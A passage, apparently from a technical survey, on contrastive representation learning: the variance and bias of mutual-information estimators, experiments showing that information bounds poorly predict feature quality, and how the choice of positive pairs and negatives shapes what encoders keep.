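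Var_mix[r] = E_mix[r²] − 1 = E_pair[r] − 1 ≥ e^I − 1.

The second step holds because weighting shuffled pairs by r gives the distribution of true pairs. The last step follows from Jensen's inequality, since log r averages to I over true pairs. With n shuffled pairs, the variance of the sample average is therefore at least (e^I − 1)/n.

For I = 10 nats and n = 1,000, this is about 22, a standard deviation of 4.7 nats. Reducing the variance to 1 would take at least 22,000 shuffled pairs. The formula holds at any n for the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimate and in the limit of large n for the Donsker–Varadhan estimate. InfoNCE has low variance, but because of its ceiling it also needs about e^I candidates to avoid a large bias.

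Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, limits the extreme values in the shuffled term:

E_pair[ f ] − log E_mix[ clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ) ].

The clip function replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A smaller τ reduces the variance but can increase the bias. In the earlier example of a runaway estimate, the critic scored −10 on mismatches, and a batch without matches gave an estimate of 13 bits when the true value was 3. Clipping 2^f to between 1/8 and 8 would lower that estimate to 6 bits. The clipped estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, but on Gaussian test problems SMILE's variance was up to nearly a hundred times lower than that of the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimator, at a similar bias.

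### Three tests that need no true value

Nobody knows the true mutual information between two natural images, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimates obey rules that the true quantity must obey:

1. Independence: if X and Y are independent, the estimate is zero.
2. Data processing: processing X or Y does not increase the estimate, and appending a processed copy of a variable to the variable itself leaves it about the same.
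3. Additivity: two independent pairs with the same distribution give twice the estimate for one pair.

They let X be an image and Y its top t rows. For the second test they used two copies of the image as X, and paired them with the top t rows and the top t − 3 rows, which adds nothing new. For the third they used two unrelated images and the top t rows of each. These are the results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs:

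| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed unless t was very small |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed unless t was very small |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed unless t was very small |
| Generative models of X, Y and the pair | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | nearly perfect |

When t was large, the three estimators that use a critic gave about the same figure for two images as for one. InfoNCE's ceiling can explain its result, because an estimate close to log K cannot double. SMILE has no such ceiling but also failed, so its lower noise was not enough to prevent this. The generative approach instead did badly when there was little information to find.

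Song and Ermon note that an estimator that is wrong by a constant factor could still be a useful objective, so additivity is a stricter test for measurement than for training. But if the estimate stops rising when the true information doubles, maximising it does little to make an encoder keep the added information.

### Estimation in 2025 and 2026

These limits led researchers to try other kinds of estimator. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families and found that none was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods, which use distances between data points and need no neural network, were often the most accurate in low dimensions. The critic-based estimators stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but could not estimate high values.

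Estimators built on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, worked better with high dimensions and high information. On a Gaussian problem with 128 nats of true information, one such estimator recovered about 100 nats, but it recovered only about 50 when the variables had the same dependence and were uniformly distributed. Diffusion estimators also needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few.

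Some failures are unrelated to sampling. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so only ρ needs estimating. Near ρ = 1, however, the result is very sensitive to small errors in ρ. When the mutual information is 6.56 nats, an error in ρ of one in a million, roughly the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, changes the estimate by about half a nat.

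Foresti and colleagues also paired photographs of the same class, so that the true mutual information was the entropy of the class, which is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for ten equally common classes. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the critic-based estimators failed completely. On 16-number embeddings that a trained network had produced from the same photographs, they estimated the 2.3 nats to within 0.02 nats. That network had already removed most of the irrelevant detail, which helps to explain why an estimator may do well on a finished representation and badly on the original images.

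A newer approach is to learn the estimator itself from examples. Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, generated 625,000 synthetic data sets with known mutual information and trained a network to predict the figure directly from the samples. Each data set had between 10 and 500 samples. These are mean squared errors for sets of 300 to 500 samples:

| Estimator | Distribution families seen in training | Unseen families |
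|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |
| KSG, a nearest-neighbour method | 27 | 43 |
| InfoNCE | 32 | 50 |
| MINE | 120,000 | 33,000 |

The unseen families came from the same software as the training data, so they are a mild test of generalisation. MIST approximately passed Song and Ermon's independence test but failed their data-processing and additivity tests, and its results were highly variable. It also can't predict values above the range in its training data. Gritsai and colleagues conclude that MIST may need further work before it is reliable as a general training objective. It did work as an objective in a small experiment, where they adjusted the weights of 32 features to raise the estimated information about an outcome. MIST picked out the two informative features more reliably than KSG or MINE.

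### An experiment with half-digits

If mutual information explained the success of contrastive training, encoders whose outputs share more of it should do better. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this on a small, controlled problem in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They split each MNIST digit into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each and trained one encoder per half to raise either the InfoNCE or the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound on the mutual information between their outputs. They then evaluated the top-half encoder by training a linear classifier to predict the digit from its output.

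A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half was about 85% accurate. Small networks trained on the labels reached about 94%. A linear classifier on a useful encoder's output should therefore exceed 85%, and 94% is a reasonable target.

The first test used invertible encoders, whose input can always be recovered from their output. Because these encoders lose no information, the true mutual information between the two outputs is the same for every setting of the weights, and an exact measure of it would give no gradient. Yet during training both the estimated bound and the accuracy rose, and the accuracy exceeded the 85% obtained from raw pixels. An increase in mutual information cannot explain this improvement.

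Tschannen and colleagues then trained the same invertible architecture to make linear classification as hard as possible. Accuracy fell below 85%, although the encoder still retained all the information in its input.

Next, they used a network that could be either invertible or non-invertible, and initialized it to nearly copy its input. They added the same random noise to both halves of a digit, so an encoder had to keep this shared noise to reach the maximum mutual information. The noise lowered the accuracy on raw pixels to about 84%. As training raised the bound, the accuracy rose, but the network became steadily harder to invert and suppressed much of the noise. It started near the true maximum of mutual information and moved away from it as its features improved.

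A further test varied the critic. Making the critic more flexible can tighten the best achievable bound but cannot loosen it. For the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound, a small neural network that took both outputs together as input gave the highest value, but the resulting features were barely better than raw pixels. A bilinear critic, x·Wy with a trainable matrix W, gave the lowest value and the most accurate classifier. With InfoNCE, all the critics came close to the ceiling, and the flexible critic again produced the worst features.

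Finally, they trained convolutional and fully connected encoders of similar size to the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4 nats. The two kinds were equally accurate when trained on labels, but here the convolutional encoder gave clearly better features, a difference that the value of the bound could not explain.

One way to explain these results is through usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined by restricting the family of predictors. A bilinear critic can score a pair well only if the encoder puts the shared information in a form that a simple function can extract, which also suits a linear classifier. A flexible critic can decode a tangled representation itself, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to untangle it.

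The experiments show that neither the amount of information nor a tight bound on it is enough to predict how useful a representation is. Information still matters, since an encoder that discards everything about the digit is useless with any classifier. The experiments used small networks, half-digits and linear evaluation, and a more powerful classifier would have hidden some of the differences.

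### Other explanations of contrastive training

Two papers defend the information account. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls more mutual information between paired representations the "ultimate goal" of InfoNCE training, and argues that more varied negatives help achieve it by making the partner harder to pick out. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) treats the Donsker–Varadhan and InfoNCE bounds as two versions of one objective that differ only in whether the logarithm is taken after averaging over all shuffled pairs or separately for each sample. On this account, tighter bounds and better estimates should give better encoders, but the half-digit experiments and the results of Ryu and colleagues are evidence against that.

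Tschannen and colleagues preferred an explanation from metric learning, a field that trains encoders to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The InfoNCE loss is equal to

L = E[ log( 1 + Σ e^(f(negative) − f(partner)) ) ],

with one term in the sum for each negative. If both views share an encoder and the critic is an inner product, this is a loss that metric learning already used under the name "multi-class K-pair loss". All that matters in it is by how much the partner outscores each negative. It gives no reason to want a flexible critic, and it predicts that the choice of negatives will matter a great deal, because easy negatives teach the encoder little.

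Experiments with contrastive predictive coding on speech support the second prediction. Van den Oord and colleagues found that negatives from the same speaker worked better than negatives from a mixture of speakers. When all candidates have the same voice, the encoder can't use the voice to identify the partner, so it has to use what is being said. This sampling scheme improved the encoder but removed the guarantee that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, because the proof requires independent negatives. Tschannen and colleagues showed on artificial data that dependent negatives can push the InfoNCE value above the true mutual information.

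A third account, from Wang and Isola in 2020, describes the geometry of the result. Let φ map each observation to a vector of length 1, and let the score be the inner product divided by the temperature τ. As the number of candidates K grows, L − log K approaches

−E_pair[ φ(x)·φ(y) ]/τ + E_x[ log E_x′[ e^(φ(x)·φ(x′)/τ) ] ],

where x′ is an unrelated observation. The first term is lowest when partners have the same vector (alignment), and the second when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere (uniformity). The prediction is that good encoders will have both properties.

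The eight-source problem shows how this differs from counting bits. Suppose one encoder places the eight sources in order along a line, and another gives them eight perpendicular directions. Both keep all 3 bits. If a later task is to separate the odd-numbered sources from the even-numbered ones, a linear classifier gets at most five of the eight right using the line, and all eight using the perpendicular directions. With the perpendicular directions, a linear classifier can also split the sources into any other two groups.

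Uniformity also has a problem, because real data may not fill the whole output space. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, trained encoders with three output dimensions on pairs that shared only two variables, and the outputs ended up occupying two dimensions. Neither uniformity over the whole output space nor plain mutual information predicts this. Mutual information is infinite for any two continuous representations that match exactly, whether they lie on a curve or a surface.

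Gui and colleagues therefore compared information after rounding the representations to a finite number of values, at finer and finer levels. They proved that an ideal encoder that minimises InfoNCE with a trainable temperature both aligns the partners and keeps the most information by this measure. The proof assumes that such an encoder exists and that the network can represent any function. Under those conditions, the best solution has maximum information, but other solutions can have it too.

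People often use these encoders to search for similar items, and Whiteley (2026) studies this use in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*. Whiteley compares two searches through the same new collection, both of which pick an item at random, with better matches more likely. One weights items by their learned similarity to the query y, while the other, an ideal search, weights each item x by the true ratio p(x|y)/p(x). Whiteley proves that InfoNCE with k negatives, after subtracting log k, differs from the average cross-entropy between the two searches by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

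On this account, a low loss predicts that searches on new data will return similar items, where "similar" means whatever the pairing process treats as similar. If each pair is two crops of one photograph, the ideal search for a crop returns other crops that could plausibly come from the same photograph. The theorem does not guarantee that a search for a crop showing a dog will also return pictures of the same breed, because that depends on the pairing.

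These accounts describe the same loss, so they are compatible. Metric learning and the geometric account explain the half-digit results better than the quantity of information does, because both concern how a representation arranges what it keeps. Whiteley's result adds a precise statement of what a low loss achieves.

### What a poor estimate implies

How well mutual information can be measured depends largely on how large it is. A label with ten equally likely classes has only 2.3 nats of entropy, so no representation can contain more than 2.3 nats of information about it. At that maximum, Song and Ermon's formula gives a minimum variance of 9/n for n shuffled pairs, or 0.009 for 1,000 pairs. The Barber–Agakov bound can also be used, with a classifier as the decoder, because the label's entropy is known. The severe limits apply when the mutual information may be hundreds of bits, such as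 between two photographs or between an image and its representation.

A high value shows that an encoder has kept at least that much information, provided that the estimate is valid and its negatives are independent. But the value may be low even when the encoder has kept the information, because the critic was too weak or the batch too small. Showing that an encoder has removed information therefore requires an upper bound or another kind of test.

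Accuracy also matters when the estimated ratio is used directly. Ryu and colleagues used log( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ) to predict which pairs of proteins interact. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks an interacting pair above a non-interacting one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their corrected version of InfoNCE scored 0.80 for enzymes called kinases and their targets, and 0.97 for signalling molecules and their receptors. An existing method that compresses the data before estimating scored 0.74 and 0.87. Ordinary InfoNCE is unsuitable here because its ratio includes an unknown factor.

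Training is more forgiving. Just as the unknown H(X) in the Barber–Agakov bound doesn't affect the gradient, an estimate can be several nats too low and still push the encoder in the right direction. What matters more is how the loss behaves during optimisation. Besides the two versions of InfoNCE, Ryu and colleagues tried three other objectives in their CIFAR-100 experiment:

| Objective | Accuracy (%) |
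|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98 |
| InfoNCE with a "none" option | 65.74 |
| χ² | 65.59 |
| Jensen–Shannon, one candidate at a time | 61.69 |
| Spherical score with a "none" option | 4.33 |

In theory, the last four objectives all recover the exact ratio at their optimum. InfoNCE is the only one that doesn't, yet it did best. The spherical score differs from the objective in the second row mainly in how it penalises wrong probabilities, but its training collapsed. The Jensen–Shannon result suggests that comparing many candidates at once helps. So whether an objective correctly measures dependence is a poor predictor of whether it will train a good encoder.

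A poor estimate of mutual information can still harm training if it stops rising when the encoder captures more shared information. The gradient of InfoNCE shrinks towards zero as the classifier's probability for the true partner approaches one, even if the two views share much more information than is needed to identify the partner. In a batch of 256, 8 bits are enough to do so, but two crops of one photograph may share far more. Once the encoder has found features that distinguish the sources in the batch, adding others does little to reduce the loss.

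## What do positive pairs make an encoder keep?

The choice of positive pairs limits what an encoder can learn from a contrastive loss. How much it learns within that limit depends on the negatives and on how easy each shared feature is to extract.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the paired views, and z₁ and z₂ their representations, each computed from its own view. Applying the data-processing inequality once for each encoder gives

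I(z₁;z₂) ≤ I(v₁;z₂) ≤ I(v₁;v₂).

Suppose v₁ consists of a shared part c and a private part s₁, v₂ consists of c and a private part s₂, and all three parts are independent. Then I(z₁;z₂) can be at most I(v₁;v₂) = H(c). Two encoders that output only c reach this maximum, so also keeping s₁ can't increase I(z₁;z₂). If both views go through the same encoder and the critic measures the angle between the outputs, keeping s₁ usually lowers the score because it makes the outputs for a positive pair differ, so training tends to remove private information.

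### What common pairings share

Designers seldom choose c directly. They choose a source, and c is whatever two observations from that source have in common. Some of it is useful and some is not:

| Paired observations | Shared, usually wanted | Shared, often unwanted | Largely private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one image | object, type of scene | overall colour, background texture | position in the frame |
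| Neighbouring moments of a recording | current word or event | microphone, background noise | fast detail |
| Two recordings of one speaker | voice | room, if it is the same | words |
| Two photographs of one scene | objects and layout | weather, if taken together | viewpoint |
| Two attempts at one task | goal | furniture, the objects present | exact route |
| Image and caption | objects and actions mentioned | style of the website | whatever the caption omits |

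The task determines whether a feature belongs in the second or third column. Two moments of a recording share the speaker's voice and the speech sounds, and the speech encoder of van den Oord and colleagues kept both.

The distance between the two observations also affects what the encoder keeps. When van den Oord and colleagues trained their encoder to predict only the next two 10-millisecond steps, a linear classifier using its features identified 28.5% of speech sounds, hardly more than with an untrained network (27.6%). Accuracy rose to 57.6% with four steps and 64.6% with twelve, then fell to 63.8% with sixteen. Sound changes smoothly, so fine acoustic detail is enough to predict the next few milliseconds. Predicting further ahead requires features that last longer, such as the speech sound itself.

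When an image is paired with text, the two share only what the writer mentioned. If captions list a dog and a sofa but not their arrangement, the arrangement appears only in the image. Robot instructions have a related problem, because "move the metal pan to the left" describes a change, which a photograph of the final state doesn't show. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, therefore paired each instruction with two images, one from before the task and one from after. A version that used only the final image failed almost completely on their robot.

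The pairing also influences where whole classes lie relative to one another. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen et al., 2022) describes the pairing as a graph in which the strength of the link between two images is the probability that they form a positive pair. Links between bulldogs and Brittany dogs are weak, but stronger than links between bulldogs and Persian cats. The paper proves that such differences can be enough for a linear classifier trained to separate Brittanys from Persians to also separate bulldogs from tabby cats. The theorem requires each breed to be well connected internally, and the links between matching breeds, such as bulldogs and Brittanys, to be stronger than those between non-matching breeds by a sufficient factor, such as eight.

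### Three bits and a choice of negatives

The toy observation from the first section has three independent bits: object, position and lighting. Suppose both views in a pair show the same object in the same lighting, but the object's position is random and independent in each view. The views then share 2 bits, and the loss does not reward the encoder for keeping the position.

The negatives can reduce this further. Suppose that all the observations in a batch have the same lighting, day in one batch and night in another. Every candidate now matches y in lighting, so the lighting cannot help to identify the partner. For a fixed value s of the lighting, the pairs are independent draws from p(v₁,v₂|s), so the proof of the InfoNCE bound applies to that distribution. Averaging over s gives

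log K − L ≤ I(v₁;v₂|s).

Since v₁ reveals the lighting, the chain rule splits the shared information into two parts:

I(v₁;v₂) = I(s;v₂) + I(v₁;v₂|s), or 2 = 1 + 1 bits.

With 64 candidates and an optimal critic, ordinary batches give a value of about 1.97 bits. Batches with constant lighting give 0.99 bits, because only the object bit then adds to the value.

An encoder may still keep the lighting if its output space has room. For example, it could place dogs by day to the east, cats by day to the west, dogs by night to the north and cats by night to the south. Within any batch the two objects are then directly opposite each other, which is the best possible arrangement, so keeping the lighting does not increase the loss. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that there is no room in another setting, where the features are independent,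 each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the output, and the number of negatives is unlimited. If all the candidates share a feature, the remaining features must fill the whole output sphere for every value of that feature, so the output carries no information about it.

Myers and colleagues used this effect deliberately. Their data came from 24 environments, so with ordinary sampling most examples in a batch would have come from different scenes. An encoder could then have matched instructions to images using only the objects present. They therefore built each batch of 256 from 128 trajectories in random order and 128 in storage order, which kept trajectories from the same scene together.

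Picking one candidate out of 256 takes 8 bits. If the 24 environments are equally common, recognising the environment provides about 4.6 of these bits in a fully shuffled batch. If 128 candidates come from one scene, recognising that scene provides only about 1 bit for those examples, and the encoder has to get the other 7 or so from what the robot did. Myers and colleagues' ablations varied other parts of the method, so the benefit of this sampling alone is unclear.

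Speech researchers do the same with voices. *A comparison of self-supervised speech representations as input features* (2020) draws negatives from other recordings of the same speaker to push the encoder to remove speaker information. *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) compares negatives from the same utterance with negatives from mixed utterances on the task of finding boundaries between speech sounds. The score rose from 71.96 to 80.23 on Buckeye, but only from 86.3 to 86.73 on TIMIT.

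Conditional negatives bound I(v₁;v₂|s), which can be larger than I(v₁;v₂) if a single view doesn't reveal s. Tschannen and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which dependent negatives pushed the InfoNCE value above the true mutual information. They added the same random offset to every pair in a batch, and a single observation didn't reveal the offset. A speaker's voice is usually easy to recognise from a single recording, so the problem should be smaller when s is the speaker.

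### The error of excluding same-source negatives

In a batch with few sources, some negatives come from the same source as the true partner. With 8 equally likely sources and 64 candidates, an average of 7.9 of the 63 negatives share the partner's source. The loss penalises the encoder for giving these negatives the same score as the partner, so they look like labelling mistakes that should be removed.

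Removing same-source negatives makes log K − L invalid as a lower bound on mutual information. In the eight-source problem, the views share 3 bits, and a perfect critic with 64 candidates and independent negatives gives an estimate of 2.92 bits. Without the same-source negatives, the partner is the only candidate from the right source, so a critic that scores matching sources high enough can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The estimate then approaches 6 bits, twice the true value. With 1,024 candidates, it would approach 10 bits.

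The proof fails because it requires the negatives to be independent of y, and here y determines which observations can be used as negatives. Calculating the reported value on separate batches with independent negatives fixes this, even if the training batches did not have them. The same critic would then score 2.92 bits.

Excluding same-source negatives can be reasonable as a training rule. If the encoder only has to recognise the source, these negatives are indistinguishable from the positive partner and add only noise. They hardly matter when there are many sources. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) notes that researchers generally consider their effect negligible. With 5,000 equally common speakers, only about 1.3% of sets of 63 negatives would contain one from the same speaker.

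Exclusion does harm when the encoder should learn something that varies within a source. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this with five ways of choosing negatives:

| Negatives come from | Speech sounds identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Several speakers, including the current recording | 64.6 |
| Several speakers, excluding the current recording | 57.3 |
| The same speaker, including the current recording | 65.5 |
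| The same speaker, excluding the current recording | 64.6 |
| The current recording only | 65.2 |

Excluding negatives from the current recording lowered the score by 7.3 points when the remaining negatives came from several speakers, because an encoder could then find the partner largely by its voice. The score fell by only 0.9 points when the remaining negatives had the same voice.

### Sharing as little as the task allows

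If a task is known, the pairing can fit it. Tian and colleagues formulated a rule for this, the InfoMin principle: the two views should share all the information that the task needs and as little else as possible. Formally, for an input x and a label y, the best views minimise I(v₁;v₂) subject to

I(v₁;y) = I(v₂;y) = I(x;y).

The proof takes two steps. Since v₁ alone already contains everything x has to tell about y, v₂ can add nothing, so I(v₂;y|v₁) = 0. The chain rule then gives

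I(v₁;v₂) = I(v₂;v₁,y) = I(v₂;y) + I(v₁;v₂|y) ≥ I(x;y).

The minimum is therefore I(x;y), and views reach it when they share nothing beyond what y explains. With such views, if each encoder is minimal sufficient for the other view, its output is also minimal sufficient for y. If the task is to name the object in the toy observation, the ideal pair shares only the object bit, and a pair that also shares the lighting exceeds the minimum by 1 bit.

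The proposition applies only to task y and assumes minimal sufficient encoders, which training does not guarantee. It predicts that as designers reduce the shared information, accuracy should first rise as irrelevant features disappear, then fall as relevant ones do too.

Tian and colleagues tested this by cutting two 64 × 64 pixel patches from the same high-resolution photograph, with the second patch shifted by d pixels both across and down. They trained an encoder for each value of d from 64 to 384 and measured linear evaluation accuracy on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. As d increased, the InfoNCE value fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at d = 128 on both sets and then declined. Varying the strength of random cropping or colour distortion produced similar curves on ImageNet.

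However, the amount of shared information did not predict accuracy on its own. In another experiment, one view was a blurred image and the other was the detail that the blur removed. The InfoNCE value was highest at a blur width of 0.7. Widening the blur from there raised accuracy up to a width of 1.0 and then lowered it, while narrowing the blur only lowered accuracy. Two pairings with the same InfoNCE value could therefore give different accuracies, depending on which features they shared.

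Another experiment by Tian and colleagues shows why the label matters. They trained a network to recode each pixel's colours into three new channels, using one channel as the first view and the other two as the second. When trained only to lower the InfoNCE value, the network usually removed too much information. With input in a colour format that separates brightness from colour, it gave 84.3% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 86.6% for the original channels. Adding a loss that kept the label predictable from each view raised accuracy to 87.0%. With ordinary red, green and blue input, training on both objectives raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0%.

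On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues combined stronger cropping, colour changes, blurring and shuffled image pieces. Linear evaluation accuracy reached 73.0% after 800 passes through the data, the best result for that network at the time, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR after 1,000. This fits the principle, but it is a weak test because so many things changed at once.

### When one shared feature crowds out another

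The moving-digit experiment, in which Tian and colleagues steered encoders towards a digit's identity or its position, also included the background photograph as a third factor. The first view was ten frames of video. The second was a single image that shared chosen factors with a later frame and had random values for the rest. These are the errors of linear classifiers on the frozen encoders:

| Factors shared | Digit, error (%) | Background, error (%) | Position, error (pixels) |
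|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8 | 53.8 | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

Random guessing gives an error of about 90% on either ten-way classification. Whenever the pair shared the background, the encoder learned almost nothing about the digit, although the digit was also available in both views. When the pair shared the digit and its position, the encoder located the digit no better than one trained on pairs that shared only the digit. The loss therefore rewards a feature only if the pair shares it, but the encoder may still fail to learn a shared feature.

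In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added a random binary number to each image as extra channels, using the same number in both views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. In a batch of 1,024, a 15-bit number is unique to its pair 97% of the time, so an encoder that reads only the number has a loss close to zero. Each additional bit doubles the batch size at which the number no longer suffices to tell pairs apart. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch size of more than a billion. The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to reconstruct its whole input.

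The same thing happens between ordinary objects. Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. They then tested how well a linear classifier recognised each digit by itself:

| Width of second digit | First digit, trained on labels (%) | First digit, SimCLR (%) | Second digit, SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
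| 40 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 99.0 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 20.3 | 99.4 |

An untrained network scores about 16.5% on the small digit. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the last figure for the small digit from 20.3% to 39.9%, still far below its original level. Crowding alone does not explain the drop, because SimCLR performed well with eight equal-sized digits on one canvas.

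Better optimisation would not necessarily help. Under the assumptions described earlier, Robinson and colleagues proved that for any given feature, some encoders that minimise the loss keep it and others discard it completely. An encoder that outputs one shared feature gives partners identical vectors and spreads unrelated items evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs a different shared feature achieves the same loss. In practice, the architecture and training procedure determine which feature the encoder keeps, and it is usually the one that is easiest to extract.

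Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss encoded colour better, but shape and texture worse. Making the task harder, with a lower temperature or with negatives that resembled the partner, improved shape and texture but made colour worse. This fits their result on negatives that share a feature, since encoding colour no longer lowers the loss when the negatives have the same colour as the partner.

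Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes it harder for the encoder to tell the partner from the negatives using the features it already relies on. It lowers the partner's similarity score by a small amount ε, raises every negative's score by ε, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. Features that barely separate the partner from the negatives are then no longer enough, though the ordinary loss still rewards the old features. On the artificial images, accuracy improved for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it rose only from 80.4% to 81.1%.

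Image-text pairs have this problem too. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to earlier findings that CLIP gives unreasonably similar vectors to images with different meanings, and notes that few methods address it directly.

*Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (Wu, Atito and colleagues, 2025) forms positive pairs from images of different classes, such as a garter snake and a table lamp. For each pair of classes, a small network selects the output dimensions on which to compare the images, so the images don't have to agree on the others. The negatives exclude both classes, which is acceptable for training but means the loss can't be interpreted as a mutual-information bound.

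Wu and colleagues ran such training for 20,000 passes over photographs of ten dog breeds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, whereas SimCLR's began to decline after 3,000 passes as its outputs came to occupy fewer dimensions. After training on all of ImageNet, the method averaged 92.7% accuracy on six other image sets, and SimCLR averaged 92.8%. The method needs class labels, so it cannot directly replace training without them.

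### When an encoder recovers everything that is shared

Under stricter conditions, an encoder must keep all the shared information. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that an image is x = f(c, s), where the content c is always the same in both views and the style s may change. The style may depend on the content, as when snow hares are white. They make these main assumptions:

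1. The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its content and style.
2. The content and style variables are continuous, and all combinations of them can occur.
3. Each style variable has a positive chance of changing between views, though not necessarily on its own.

The encoder g is smooth and has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. It minimises

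E_pair[ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² ] − H(g(x)).

The first term rewards alignment and the second rewards uniformity, much as InfoNCE does with many negatives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that any encoder that minimizes this objective keeps all the information about the content and nothing else.

The argument starts by showing that some function of the content alone reaches the minimum loss, because it gives both members of a positive pair the same output and spreads its outputs evenly over the output space. Every other minimiser must therefore have both properties. If an encoder's output depended on style, a change of style would sometimes give the two members of a pair different outputs. And if the encoder merged different contents, it could not fill every output dimension evenly, so a minimiser must be an invertible function of the content.

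This appears to contradict the result of Robinson and colleagues that a minimiser can discard a shared feature, but the two results assume different output sizes. In their setting, a single feature can fill the output sphere, so the others are optional. Here the output has one dimension for each content variable, so omitting any of them would leave part of the space empty. In practice, nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has, so the output size can't be deliberately set to match.

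In simulations with five content and five style variables, the representation explained 98 to 100% of the variation in content. It explained 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content and every style variable changed between views. When style depended on content, it explained 80%, because content then helps predict style. The representation can therefore still be statistically dependent on style even if the encoder uses only content.

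Von Kügelgen and colleagues then tested the theory on rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. Their encoder had eight outputs. The first column below gives the accuracy of a linear classifier, for which guessing gives 0.14, and the others give the share of variation explained:

| How the two views differ | Object class | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
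|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Hues changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

With small crops alone, the encoder recorded the background hue perfectly but did not record the object. Adding colour distortion to the crops raised object-class accuracy to 100%, so the crops did contain the class information. Colour distortion alone gave only 42%, although changing the hues in the renderer gave 100%. Distorting the colours of a finished image leaves every edge and shadow in place, so the two views still share pixel-level detail that the encoder can use to match them without the object's class.

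## What is lost when only shared information is kept?

A contrastive loss does not reward an encoder for keeping information that appears in only one of two paired views. Some researchers want to remove this unshared information more thoroughly because they regard it as noise, while others want to restore some of it because a later task may need it.

### The case for removing the rest

Let T be the answer to a later task, such as the class of an object. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, assume that the two views are mutually redundant for T:

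I(v₁;T|v₂) = 0 and I(v₂;T|v₁) = 0.

If two views are mutually redundant for T, anyone who has seen one learns nothing more about T from the other. Two photographs of a chair from different angles are mutually redundant for naming it if each shows the chair clearly. In *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020) relax this assumption to I(v₁;T|v₂) ≤ ε for some small ε. They note that the assumption fails when, for example, an alteration adds so much noise that it hides the object.

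Discarding information requires some assumption about the task. Federici and colleagues prove that if one representation has less information about the input than another, there is a task for which only the one with more information is useful.

Their method splits the content of z₁ into a shared and an unshared part:

I(v₁;z₁) = I(v₂;z₁) + I(v₁;z₁|v₂).

The encoders are random, so each view gives a distribution over outputs. The unshared part equals the average divergence of p(z₁|v₁) from p(z₁|v₂), the best guess at z₁ from the other view. Replacing that best guess with any other distribution computed from v₂ can only increase the average, and the second encoder supplies one:

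I(v₁;z₁|v₂) ≤ E_pair[ D( p(z₁|v₁) ‖ p(z₂|v₂) ) ].

The multi-view information bottleneck maximises a lower bound on I(z₁;z₂) minus β times this divergence, averaged over both directions. The β term penalises only the unshared part. Tsai and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance between z₁ and z₂, which trains the encoder to make its outputs predictable from the other view. If both random encoders add Gaussian noise of the same fixed size, the two penalties are equal up to a constant factor.

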